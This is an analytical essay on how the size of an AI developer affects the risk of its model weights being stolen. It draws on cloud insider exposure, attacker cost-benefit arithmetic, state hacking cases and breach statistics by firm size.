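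If a developer rents its computing, those people are not on its payroll but still have access. The developer is also exposed to the provider's system administrators, who may be able to control machines remotely, and to other customers if they share the hardware. In 2025 the security firm Wiz found a flaw in Nvidia's software for running programs in isolated compartments. A malicious customer could have used the flaw to break out of a compartment and take over a shared machine.

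In return, the developer gets the provider's security team. Large cloud companies employ specialists in firmware, hardware and physical security, whom a start-up would struggle to hire even with billions of dollars. RAND's SL3 benchmark of at least two dozen security staff would be nearly half of a 50-person company. For a company that small, a good provider probably reduces the overall risk of theft, even though it adds hundreds of people who work near the machines. A cheap provider with a weak security team could easily increase that risk.

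Large developers also rent computing, so exposure to a provider's insiders isn't unique to small ones. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI, a rival developer formerly called xAI. Large developers may also have to use several providers to get enough capacity, as OpenAI does, whereas a smaller buyer may be able to choose the most secure one. But a large customer can more easily insist on separate halls, audits and vetted technicians. This leverage probably depends more on the size of the contract than the size of the staff, so a start-up ordering a gigawatt of capacity should have plenty of it.

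Investors can also ask for access that ordinary landlords wouldn't. Safe Superintelligence has strict office security. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* (2025) reported that job candidates had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks wireless signals. Yet Nvidia invested after gaining rare access to the company's secret research, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). We don't know how much Nvidia saw or how many of its employees saw it. Granting access may have been worth the risk, but a developer that needs someone else to pay for its computing may have to let more people learn its methods.

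### Isolated machines and encryption at training scale

Defenders of the small closed team can reply that it should rent machines nobody else uses and lock the provider's staff out of them. Much of this is practical now. The team can rent a separate hall with its own network, run its own scheduling software and keep the encryption keys for its disks and checkpoints. When a server fails, the software moves its work elsewhere and shuts it down before a technician may open it. Memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, and a stolen disk can't be read without the key. A camera and a second technician can make it harder to attach anything to the machine during the repair.

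This leaves the weights exposed while the machines are running. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during that time, but it is harder to use for training than for serving customers. Nvidia says that Vera Rubin can extend the protection across a rack of 72 accelerators. One copy on 2,000 accelerators would occupy 28 racks, and all 100,000 accelerators would occupy nearly 1,400. Shards and corrections would constantly move between racks, so the developer would have to encrypt that traffic without slowing training much, since a 5 percent slowdown would waste the equivalent of 5,000 accelerators.

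Training code also changes much more often than the software that serves a finished model, and someone has to review and approve each version before it can receive the keys. If researchers change the code 20 times a day, they will be tempted to approve changes automatically, and a single bad change could then write the weights somewhere unprotected. A small team may have fewer changes to review because it runs fewer projects, but it also has fewer people who can review them independently.

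The reply therefore holds fairly well for a provider's ordinary technicians and its other customers, but less well for a host that is willing to tamper with the machines, as is also true of copies held by partners. Thiergart expects SL5 to require AI developers, cloud companies and the government to build a solution together.

She also wants developers to simplify the software and hardware they train on, which a small team might find easier. If it has one model and one line of research, it may not need a scheduler that hundreds of people share, or have years of old tools that somebody still depends on. But it has to keep the system simple deliberately, because 50 researchers can also write a very complicated one.

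### What grows with computing and what grows with staff

Suppose that 200 people at a provider could reach the weights, that a small developer has 20 insiders of its own and that a large one has 100. Each person has the 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of being compromised used in the earlier tables. The provider's people make the two developers look much more alike:

| Who can reach the weights | Yearly risk, small developer | Yearly risk, large developer |
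|---|---|---|
| The developer's own insiders only | 2% | 9.5% |
| Those insiders and all 200 people at the provider | 20% | 26% |
| The same, but each person at the provider has only a 1 in 100 chance of finding a way in | 2.2% | 9.7% |

A small developer loses most of its security advantage on an open cluster but keeps nearly all of it on a well-isolated one. The size of its attack surface therefore depends largely on how well it can lock out the people who run its machines, which is an engineering problem that money helps to solve.

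The number of technicians, repairs, network devices and parallel copies grows with the cluster, no matter who uses it. Exposure to suppliers depends on how many the developer needs, and even a small cluster has several. The number of employee accounts, offices and conversations mostly grows with the staff, as does the number of former employees who know how the models work. But a small staff doesn't always mean few departures. Thinking Machines Lab lost a third of its team, and Daniel Gross, co-founder and chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta in 2025.

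Methods are held partly on the cluster and partly by the staff. The training code runs on the cluster and contains much of the recipe, so anyone who can read the machines' memory may learn that part without approaching a researcher. The knowledge of why the code is written as it is and which experiments failed stays with the staff, and a small team can keep it among fewer people however many accelerators it rents.

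Cloud companies could greatly improve these estimates by publishing how many people can enter a training hall or administer its machines, and how often they use that access while a customer's model is running.

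## Whether state attackers overlook small developers

A developer with weak security can keep its model weights from being stolen if nobody tries to steal them. Some people who favour small closed teams expect foreign intelligence services to target OpenAI and Google and overlook 50 researchers in a rented office. If they are right, a small developer could manage with less security than a large one, even if its weights would be easier for a determined thief to steal.

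### The attacker's choice

Suppose an attacker goes ahead when the chance of success, *s*, times the value of the prize, *V*, is greater than the cost, *C*:

*s* × *V* > *C*

The cost, *C*, includes the hackers' time, the secret software flaws they may use up and the diplomatic trouble if someone catches them. Obscurity does not change *s*, *V* or *C*. For example, a frontier model is worth the same to an attacker whether or not its developer is well known. Obscurity only lowers *q*, the attacker's estimate of the chance that a developer has such a model. The attacker goes ahead when *q* × *s* × *V* > *C*.

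The table below uses invented numbers and values a frontier model at $1 billion.

| Developer | *q* | *s* | *C* | Attacker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, strong security | 100% | 2% | $10 million | $10 million |
| Small, weak security, unknown | 1% | 20% | $5 million | −$3 million |
| Small, weak security, after a large funding round | 20% | 20% | $5 million | $35 million |
| Small, strong security, after a large funding round | 20% | 2% | $10 million | −$6 million |
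| Small, strong security, after publishing a strong model | 100% | 2% | $10 million | $10 million |

The unknown developer with weak security is safe only while the attacker puts *q* below 2.5 percent, whereas strong security would raise that threshold to 50 percent. Obscurity therefore protects a developer much more when its security is already strong, which makes it a poor substitute for security.

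An attacker can also scout first. If $50,000 of scouting would reveal whether the developer with weak security has a frontier model, it is worth the money as long as *q* is above about 1 in 3,900. Obscurity also protects a developer less when a stolen model would be more valuable. If a government thinks a model could decide a war, *V* may be $100 billion instead of $1 billion, and the attack is worthwhile at a *q* of 1 in 4,000 even without scouting.

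The formula also doesn't account for intelligence services' limited number of good hackers. The most capable states are unlikely to use one of their few top-priority operations on a little-known start-up, but the groups one step down RAND's scale can run enough operations to target a few such companies.

### How obscurity ends

A developer stops being obscure as soon as it publishes a strong model, because anyone can test it. Raising money and acquiring computing power often expose it sooner. Journalists report large funding rounds, and a developer that wants 100,000 accelerators has to tell a chip maker or a cloud company. Satellite images can show a new data centre, though not who is renting the machines inside.

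A developer has to raise money and order chips before it can train a frontier model, so signs of its ambition usually appear before the weights exist. Obscurity therefore protects it best early on, when it has little worth stealing. The main exception is a team that discovers a valuable method on a small budget, since it may attract no attention until it publishes.

Hackers can respond to an announcement within days. In July 2020, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men, Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi, with hacking for their own profit and for China's Ministry of State Security. Williams reports in *DOJ Charges Chinese Hackers for Trying to Steal COVID-19 Research* that the indictment accuses them of probing a Maryland biotech firm about a week after it announced work on a COVID-19 vaccine, and of targeting a California firm one day after it announced research on antiviral drugs.

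The indictment doesn't name the firms, and the Californian one may have been Gilead Sciences, which has thousands of employees. But Moderna, which then had roughly 800, told Reuters that the FBI had alerted it to suspected reconnaissance by the same hackers. These are allegations, and according to DW's *US charges Chinese hackers with targeting COVID-19 research* (2020), the indictment did not indicate whether the men obtained any COVID-19 research.

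### How long a developer would have to stay hidden

Suppose a stolen model is valuable to a rival state for a year after training ends, and the state needs six months to steal a developer's weights after noticing it. The developer would then have to stay unnoticed until six months after training ends. If a funding round reveals the developer a year before training ends, the attackers could be inside its network six months before the final weights exist.

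Attackers who already have a way in need much less time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* says that Li and Dong frequently went back to organisations they had already stolen from, sometimes years later. If hackers broke into a start-up before it had anything interesting, their software may still be on its servers when it trains its first good model.

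Staying hidden is harder for a developer that plans to work in secret for years. If a state has a 5 percent chance of noticing the developer each month, the developer has a 54 percent chance of staying hidden for one year but only a 16 percent chance of staying hidden for three. Safe Superintelligence could hardly have tried to stay hidden, because its co-founder Ilya Sutskever was famous before the company existed. If the thief wants to use the model to do harm, the developer has to stay hidden for as long as the model is dangerous.

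### Evidence that prominence attracts attackers

Phil Venables, a former security chief of Google Cloud, said in October 2026 that concentrating so much value in a handful of AI companies makes them bigger targets, Mint reported. This is plausible, but a company's stock-market value includes its customers and brand, which a thief can't copy. Venables also said that the money and resources needed to train a model make it more valuable to steal. That reasoning applies equally to a 50-person firm with an enormous cluster. Venables cited no figures on attacks, and he invests in security companies.

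Forethought argued that a single Western project might provoke more serious and earlier attacks, leaving the project less time to prepare its defences. Forethought expected China in particular to try harder. Less capable thieves would probably fail against the project's stronger security, so merging might do more to keep the weights from terrorists or criminals than from China. But a national project would attract China's attention because of what China would infer about American intentions. A government project with 60 staff could provoke the same response, so the argument is only partly about size.

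American agencies have documented one kind of copying that does concentrate on famous developers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six Chinese firms of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. The firms allegedly collected billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Anthropic alleged that three Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. China rejects the accusations.

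The copiers seem to have chosen the best models they could reach. But distillation requires a model that outsiders can query, so a team that sells nothing would escape it even if it were well known. The campaigns also don't involve breaking in to copy weights.

There is little public evidence of states attacking frontier models directly. In late 2025, Google's threat analysts had not observed any state-backed hacking groups doing so, according to *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025*. It is therefore hard to say whether states prefer large developers or neglect small ones.

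### Small organisations that states did not overlook

In 2016, hackers broke into an Australian aerospace subcontractor with about 50 employees and took some 30 gigabytes of data, including material on the F-35 fighter. One person ran all of its computers, and some of its systems still had default passwords. The Australian government did not name the attacker and said it might not have been a state. In 2022, American agencies said Russian state hackers had been targeting US defence contractors, both large and small, for at least two years.

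Small defence suppliers hold secrets belonging to large customers, and an attacker can find these suppliers by looking for the customers' contractors. An AI start-up that works for a government or a larger developer could attract attention in the same way, even if its own website reveals little. A team with no such customers is harder to find.

Hackers can break into firms they haven't singled out. Prosecutors say Li and Dong broke into hundreds of organisations, mostly through publicly known flaws in common software. According to Anchorage Daily News' *US accuses China of sponsoring criminal hackers targeting coronavirus vaccine research* (2020), their victims that year included a British AI firm, a Spanish defence contractor and an Australian solar engineering company. Each break-in took so little effort that the hackers didn't need to be confident that any particular victim was valuable.

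Managed service providers, which run other companies' computer systems, make this cheaper still. In 2018, American prosecutors accused two members of the Chinese hacking group APT10 of breaking into such providers and using their access to reach clients in at least 12 countries. If breaking into a provider with 200 clients costs $5 million, that is $25,000 per client. For the developer with weak security in the table, the attack would then be worthwhile at a *q* of 1 in 8,000 instead of 1 in 40. Small firms are especially likely to hire a provider because they can't afford a full IT department.

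More recent campaigns have targeted AI research outside the famous labs. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a Chinese state group, UNC6508, that targets proprietary AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. Even if many of those institutions are large, their AI groups may be small.

Another group, TA419, emailed AI experts at universities, think tanks and law firms in July 2026, posing as a former White House official. *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) reports that the emails invited them to join an invented "AI Policy Advisory Committee" and led those who replied to a fake login page. NDTV Profit's *Chinese Hackers Posed As US AI Experts To Target Policy Researchers* reports that the group targeted fewer than ten people and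 seemed to want information on American policy as well as technology. A state-linked group was therefore willing to write tailored emails to a handful of people. But experts who advise governments are easy to find, so the campaign is weak evidence about whether the group would have found a team that kept its work quiet.

Criminals are a separate problem, because they can profit from any victim that will pay, without knowing whether it is near the frontier. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* describes an extortion gang that stole a healthcare organisation's own AI models and threatened to publish its data.

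### North Korean workers under false names

North Korea has thousands of technology workers apply for remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen or invented identities, mainly to earn money for the government. When a company hires one, it mails a laptop to what it thinks is the worker's home. A paid accomplice there plugs it in and connects a device that lets the worker control it from abroad. Help Net Security's *Elite members of North Korean society fake their way into Western paychecks* (2026) puts the annual revenue at about $500 million and reports that the work can extend to extortion and theft of proprietary information.

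In April 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* described a scheme that placed fraudulent remote IT workers in more than 100 American companies, many of them in the Fortune 500. An overseas conspirator also took export-controlled files from a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

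Amazon says it has blocked at least 1,800 North Korean applicants since April 2024. Its security chief, Stephen Schmidt, said they increasingly want jobs in AI and machine learning, according to Digi24's *„Mini-armata” de angajați falși a lui Kim Jong Un a invadat Europa*. He also said the problem isn't limited to large American companies. Google's Jamie Collier told one client that it had hired a North Korean, and the client asked if Collier was certain, because the man was one of its best employees.

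Obscurity gives a small developer almost no protection against impostors who want a salary, because they can find it through its job advertisements. A large developer advertises more jobs, but it can also afford staff to look for impostors. A small team that interviews everyone in person and works in one office should be fairly safe, while a start-up of the same size that hires programmers it has never met is an easy target. Once hired, an impostor who came for the wages may discover that the employer has something much more valuable to steal.

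### Whether weak defences cancel low visibility

With the numbers in the table, an attacker only needs to think there is a 7.5 percent chance that the small developer with weak security has a frontier model to gain as much on average from attacking it as from attacking the large one. Weak security can therefore offset low visibility even when the attacker is far from sure that the small developer has a frontier model.

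Small developers' defences looked weak in 2024. John Carlin, a former US justice official, said some smaller AI companies he had spoken to or advised "just haven't thought about it at all", according to Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024). He thought this was particularly true of start-ups whose investors wanted products quickly. Google and Microsoft, by contrast, had been running counter-espionage programmes for years.

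Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American agencies, told The Washington Times (2024) that security was "far lower" at smaller labs. His team also harshly criticized the leading labs. It had heard that a security official at one of them wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model as good as the lab's had appeared. But a competent thief might keep a stolen model hidden, so the absence of copies is also weak evidence that a small developer's models haven't been stolen.

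By late 2026, warnings about the threat were much harder for developers of any size to miss. The distillation advisory named firms and methods, and the FBI's director called protecting AI secrets one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. But the best-documented improvements are at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train their staff to recognise spies. Safe Superintelligence's strict office rules show that a small firm can take espionage seriously, but few start-ups have its money. Nobody seems to have surveyed the ordinary start-ups that Carlin had in mind. His advice to them was at least cheap to follow, since it began with listing their proprietary data and who could access it. He also noted that regional FBI offices would brief them on the threats they faced.

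*AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that criminals and states also increasingly use AI to automate and scale their attacks. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Chinese and North Korean hackers use it to analyse stolen information and impersonate recruiters. Cheaper attacks raise the risk more for obscure firms than for famous ones, which were already worth attacking. If the cost of attacking the small developer with weak security fell from $5 million to $1 million, the developer would be safe only while the attacker estimated *q* at below 0.5 percent.

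### What governments and developers could count

American agencies often learn of an intrusion before the victim does, as the FBI apparently did with Moderna. They could publish each year how many AI developers of each size they had warned about attempted state intrusions, and how many developers of that size exist. If they had warned 8 of 10 large developers and 3 of 30 small ones, the case that obscurity protects small developers would look much stronger, unless the agencies had watched the large ones more closely. Developers' own reports would have a worse bias, because a firm with no security team notices fewer attacks.

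Researchers also need to separate the effect of size from that of visibility. The most useful comparison might be of the same small developers before and after they announce a funding round or publish a model. An outside security firm could install identical monitoring at 20 start-ups and count phishing emails, suspicious job applicants and attempted break-ins for six months on either side of the announcement. If state-linked attempts rose from one a month to ten, obscurity had been keeping attackers away. If they stayed at one a month, attackers either had known about the start-ups all along or still had no interest in them, and a matched group of large developers would help to show which.

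## What breach records show about organisation size

Nobody publishes how often model weights are stolen, but governments, insurers and security firms have counted ordinary breaches for years. Their figures can show whether large organisations suffer more breaches than small ones, and whether the risk grows in proportion to the number of staff.

### Breaches by number of employees

The best figures by headcount are in the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). The polling firm Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 2,112 UK businesses between August and December 2025 and asked about the previous 12 months.

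| Size band | Employees | Firms surveyed | Any breach or attack | Cyber crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 1–9 | 1,154 | 42% | 17% |
| Small | 10–49 | 507 | 46% | 24% |
| Medium | 50–249 | 296 | 65% | 41% |
| Large | 250 or more | 155 | 69% | 48% |

A "breach or attack" includes failed attempts, such as a fraudulent email that nobody opened. Cyber crime is narrower and mostly covers attacks that got past a firm's defences, and phishing that either fooled somebody or was tailored to the firm.

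Forty-eight percent of large firms reported a cyber crime, nearly three times the rate among micro firms. Because the sample included only 155 large firms, that figure has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, or more once weighting is included. The gap between medium and large firms may therefore be chance, but the gap between micro and large firms is far too big to be chance.

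### From the firm's risk to risk per employee

To compare risk with headcount, we can run the insider formula backwards and ask how much risk each employee would have to bring to produce the rates in the survey. If every employee brings the same independent risk, *h*, then:

*h* = −ln(1 − rate) / staff

The logarithm is needed because a firm's chance of suffering at least one crime can't exceed 100 percent, however many people it employs. The table uses assumed average headcounts of 4, 20, 100 and 1,000 for the size bands. For cyber crime at micro firms, *h* is −ln(0.83) / 4, or about 0.047 per employee, which is 47 per 1,000 employees.

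| Size band | Assumed staff | *h* per 1,000 employees, any breach or attack | *h* per 1,000 employees, cyber crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 4 | 136 | 47 |
| Small | 20 | 31 | 14 |
| Medium | 100 | 10 | 5.3 |
| Large | 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.65 |

Large firms have 250 times the staff of micro firms but only 3.5 times the total risk of cyber crime (*h* times staff), so their risk per employee is about 70 times lower. On average, doubling the staff raises a firm's total risk by about 17 percent.

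Other assumptions about headcount wouldn't reverse this result. Even if every micro firm had nine employees and every large firm only 250, headcount would rise 28-fold, which is still eight times as much as the risk. The survey found a rate of 24 percent for small firms and 41 percent for medium ones. If risk rose in proportion to staff, the micro firms' 17 percent would imply rates of 61 and 99 percent.

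Because *h* falls with size, the average employee of a large firm brings less risk than the average employee of a small one. Large firms still have more risk in total, but they also have far more employees, and presumably more revenue, for each unit of risk. This fits the claim that a large developer has more to defend, but it doesn't support the claim that security costs a large developer more per unit of output. If *h* had risen with size, that would have been evidence for a true diseconomy of scale. A constant *h* would have meant that risk grows in proportion to staff, as the insider formula assumes.

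A developer with one valuable set of weights should still care most about its total risk, because a large firm could have a low risk per employee and yet be three times as likely as a small rival to lose its weights in a given year.

In Hadshar's example, a government merges three labs of 100 people into one project of 1,000. At these rates, the chance that at least one of three independent medium firms suffers a cyber crime in a year is 79 percent (1 − 0.59³), compared with 48 percent for one large firm. For ordinary crime, then, the merger would reduce the risk even though it more than tripled the staff. The same may not be true of espionage, as Forethought warned.

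The calculation treats incidents as independent, but they aren't. Businesses that suffered any cyber crime suffered an average of 19, with a median of three. So *h* is useful for comparing firms of different sizes, but it is not a count of crimes per employee.

The survey's closest measure of insider risk is unauthorised access to files by staff, including by accident. Six percent of large firms and 3 percent of medium ones reported it, so firms with ten times the staff had roughly twice the risk. But each percentage represents only about nine firms.

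### Incidents by revenue

Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) groups firms by revenue. It covers 2008 to 2024 and draws on a database of more than 150,000 publicly known incidents. An incident is any event that compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a firm's information, so accidental leaks and system failures count as well as intrusions. Cyentia compared the number of incidents in each group with the number of firms in it, and modelled a firm's chance of having at least one incident in a year.

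| Annual revenue | Incidents relative to number of firms | Yearly probability relative to the overall median |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10 million | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| $10–100 million | 2.1 | 0.67 |
| $100 million–1 billion | 7.2 | 0.80 |
| $1–10 billion | 32 | 1.20 |
| $10–100 billion | 77 | 2.49 |
| Over $100 billion | 620 | 3.46 |

By the first measure, the largest firms have about 1,200 times as many incidents per firm as the smallest. But revenue rises roughly tenfold with each row of the table, while incidents per firm rise between 2.4 and 8 times. Incidents seem to grow more slowly than revenue, just as cyber crime grows more slowly than staff numbers in the UK survey. The step to the very largest firms may be an exception, since incidents there could grow almost in proportion to revenue.

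By the second measure, the largest firms are less than six times as likely as the smallest to have an incident. The measures differ partly because the second counts a firm with 50 incidents in a year only once, and partly because Cyentia calculated the probabilities using only organisations already in its database. This leaves out the many small firms with no recorded incident, which makes small firms look riskier than they are. An earlier edition of the study, described by Claims Journal (2020), gave the 250 largest American firms about a 50 percent yearly chance of a breach and small and mid-sized firms 2 percent, a 25-fold gap. Large firms have more incidents in all three comparisons, but how many more depends heavily on the method.

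The gap in yearly probability between large and small firms has narrowed since 2008. The probability has more than doubled for smaller firms and fallen by either a third or a half for firms with revenue above $100 billion (Cyentia Institute gives both figures). The data don't show why, but Cyentia speculates that criminals have turned to easier targets, or that large firms' security budgets have kept pace with their growing attack surfaces.

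*Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (Kamiya et al., 2021) compared listed American companies, which faced broadly similar disclosure rules. It found that successful attacks were more common at companies that were larger, belonged to the Fortune 500, had high market valuations or had more intangible assets. Headcount is therefore probably not the only thing that attracts attackers. The study included no start-ups, but a start-up with 50 employees and a valuation in the tens of billions shares some of the traits that seem to make large companies targets.

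Counts of victims are easier to find than rates, but easier to misread. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 31,000 incidents from October 2024 to November 2025. More than 22,000 were breaches, which Verizon defines as incidents with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. Small and medium-sized firms had 7,256 of the incidents, but we don't know how many such firms Verizon's contributors were watching, so we can't turn that count into a rate.

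According to Smart Industry's *SMBs, manufacturers are the most vulnerable to cyberattacks, Verizon report finds*, small and medium-sized firms made up 96 percent of the known ransomware victims in Verizon's data. But micro and small firms alone make up 97 percent of UK businesses, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*, so criminals who picked victims at random would produce a similar figure.

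Many criminals may pay little attention to an organisation's size. Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* quotes Verizon's view that many attacks are opportunistic and have little to do with the victim's revenue. Compromised passwords or other credentials (38 percent) and unpatched devices at the edge of victims' networks (29 percent) mattered more.

### Security practice by size

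Larger UK firms take many more precautions, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The "all businesses" column below mostly describes firms with fewer than 50 employees, because nearly all businesses are that small.

| Practice | All businesses | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber risk assessment in the past year | 30% | 62% | 72% |
| Some monitoring of systems or users | 48% | 80% | 91% |
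| Formal incident response plan | 25% | 57% | 76% |
| Staff training in the past year | 19% | 54% | 84% |
| Two-factor authentication | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| Policy of installing security updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% |
| Review of risks from immediate suppliers | 15% | 30% | 48% |

Small firms rarely have a specialist in charge of cyber security. Interviewers asked for the person most responsible for it, and at micro firms only 3 percent of them worked in IT. At large firms, 26 percent were IT directors and another 13 percent were IT managers, technicians or administrators. Many smaller firms hire outside help instead. About 64 percent of small firms and 70 percent of medium ones have an external security provider, compared with 42 percent of large firms, which probably rely more on their own staff.

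In follow-up interviews, most organisations had never tested their incident plans, or had not done so recently, so the plans may not work. A respondent at a large manufacturer said that the company's undocumented, untested plan "keeps me awake at night".

Security doesn't always improve steadily with size, either. *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025), from the US government's Office of Financial Research, used preparedness scores from CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk. It found a U-shaped relationship between preparedness and revenue, most clearly in finance, where mid-sized firms may be less prepared relative to the risks they face. A fast-growing AI developer could pass through a similar weak period, when it has outgrown a small team's simple arrangements but hasn't yet built a large firm's defences. However, the scores compare different firms at one time, so they don't show that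 individual firms get worse as they grow.

Spending per employee would be a better test of the argument about fixed costs, but good public figures by firm size are scarce.

The finding that risk grows more slowly than staff is hard to interpret because large firms take stronger precautions, and their breach rates already reflect this. Large firms might suffer far more breaches if they took only a small firm's precautions. The figures therefore can't show whether a large developer would carry more risk than a small one if both spent the same on security.

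### What the records miss

Large firms probably report more cyber crime partly because they notice more of it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology suggests this as a possible reason for the lower rates at micro and small firms. If every affected large firm noticed the crime, but only 35 percent of affected micro firms did, the true rate would be 48 percent for both. Large firms' risk per employee, relative to micro firms, would then be even lower than the reported rates suggest. Missed intrusions therefore weaken the evidence that large firms are riskier and strengthen the evidence that risk grows more slowly than staff numbers.

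Public databases are also biased towards large companies, because listed American companies must disclose serious incidents to investors and journalists take more interest in famous companies. Cyentia Institute also suspects that some incidents at subsidiaries are recorded under the parent company in its data, which would make holding companies look worse. The UK survey relies on firms' own answers, which avoids most of these problems, so its smaller gap between large and small firms is probably closer to the truth.

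Most of the recorded incidents are also very different from the theft of a model. In the UK survey, 93 percent of the businesses that suffered a cyber crime had experienced phishing. Only 3 percent of all businesses, and 6 percent of large ones, suffered a cyber crime other than phishing. The figure for large firms was 15 percent a year earlier, so a sample of this size can't measure the rarer crimes reliably.

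Ransomware was involved in 48 percent of the breaches in Verizon's data. Extortionists have to tell victims what they have done to get paid, whereas a spy who copies a file tries to leave no sign. Breach records will therefore include a much larger share of extortion cases than of espionage cases.

Verizon attributes 100 percent of breaches at small and medium-sized firms to outsiders with financial motives. In the information sector, which includes firms of all sizes, insiders were involved in 11 percent of breaches, sometimes through honest mistakes, and espionage was a motive in 16 percent. People who favour small closed teams could take this as evidence that small firms have few disloyal employees and don't interest foreign governments.

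But small firms are also less likely to investigate. About 99 percent of their incidents in Verizon's data were confirmed breaches, compared with roughly 71 percent of incidents overall. This suggests that Verizon's contributors often learn about an attack on a small firm only after criminals have stolen its data and demanded money. They would rarely hear about a quiet theft by an employee or a state.

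### Leaked keys and an open database at AI firms

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek secured it after Wiz reported the problem. DeepSeek had only about 160 employees, so a small staff did not prevent this basic mistake.

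Later that year, Wiz examined the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies, and found that 65 percent had leaked working passwords or keys on GitHub. One company had exposed a key that gave access to about 1,000 private models. That exposure is closer to the theft of weights than anything in the general surveys.

The companies in Wiz's examples show no simple effect of size. One that leaked had no public repositories and only 14 members in its GitHub organisation, while another with 60 public repositories and 28 members had leaked nothing. This kind of leak probably becomes more likely as a firm hires, because employees sometimes put company keys in their personal repositories, but comparing two small companies can't show by how much. Wiz also sells tools for finding such problems, so it has a commercial reason to publicise them, though DeepSeek's exposed database was still a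 serious lapse.

### From an ordinary breach to stolen weights

The UK survey's nearest equivalent to stolen weights is the loss of assets, trade secrets or intellectual property. Among firms that had a breach or attack, 3 percent of large ones reported such a loss, compared with less than 0.5 percent of all businesses. The 3 percent is about three firms, far too few to estimate how this risk changes with size.

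The survey's size bands also don't suit AI developers well. OpenAI and Anthropic, with thousands of employees each, are in the same band as a firm with 250. Safe Superintelligence and DeepSeek, at their last reported headcounts, are in the medium band. The most relevant cyber-crime rates are therefore 41 percent for medium firms and 48 percent for large ones, a much smaller gap than between micro and large firms.

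Insurance records suggest that the damage from an incident also increases with size. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) collected 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024, 98 percent of them from firms with revenue below $2 billion. Only 0.7 percent of these smaller firms' claims reached $5 million, compared with 24 percent of the larger firms' claims. This pattern is a poor guide to the damage from stolen weights, because a frontier model is worth the same to a thief whatever the size of the firm that trained it.

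Breach records are most useful for estimating how often attackers get a first foothold, such as an employee's password. To steal the weights, an attacker must then get from that foothold to the servers that hold them:

chance of theft = chance of a foothold × chance of reaching the weights from it

A developer's risk of weight theft depends heavily on how often a foothold leads to the weights. In the known intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic, outsiders got a foothold but, as far as anyone has disclosed, did not reach the weights. Suppose a small developer has a 41 percent yearly chance of giving an attacker a foothold, and 2 percent of footholds lead to the weights. Its yearly risk of theft is about 0.8 percent. If a large developer has a 48 percent chance of a foothold but only 1 percent lead to the weights, its risk is about 0.5 percent. If the same share of footholds led to the weights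 at both, the large developer's risk would be about 1.2 times the small one's. A modest difference in how well the two isolate their weights could therefore outweigh the difference in how often attackers get in.
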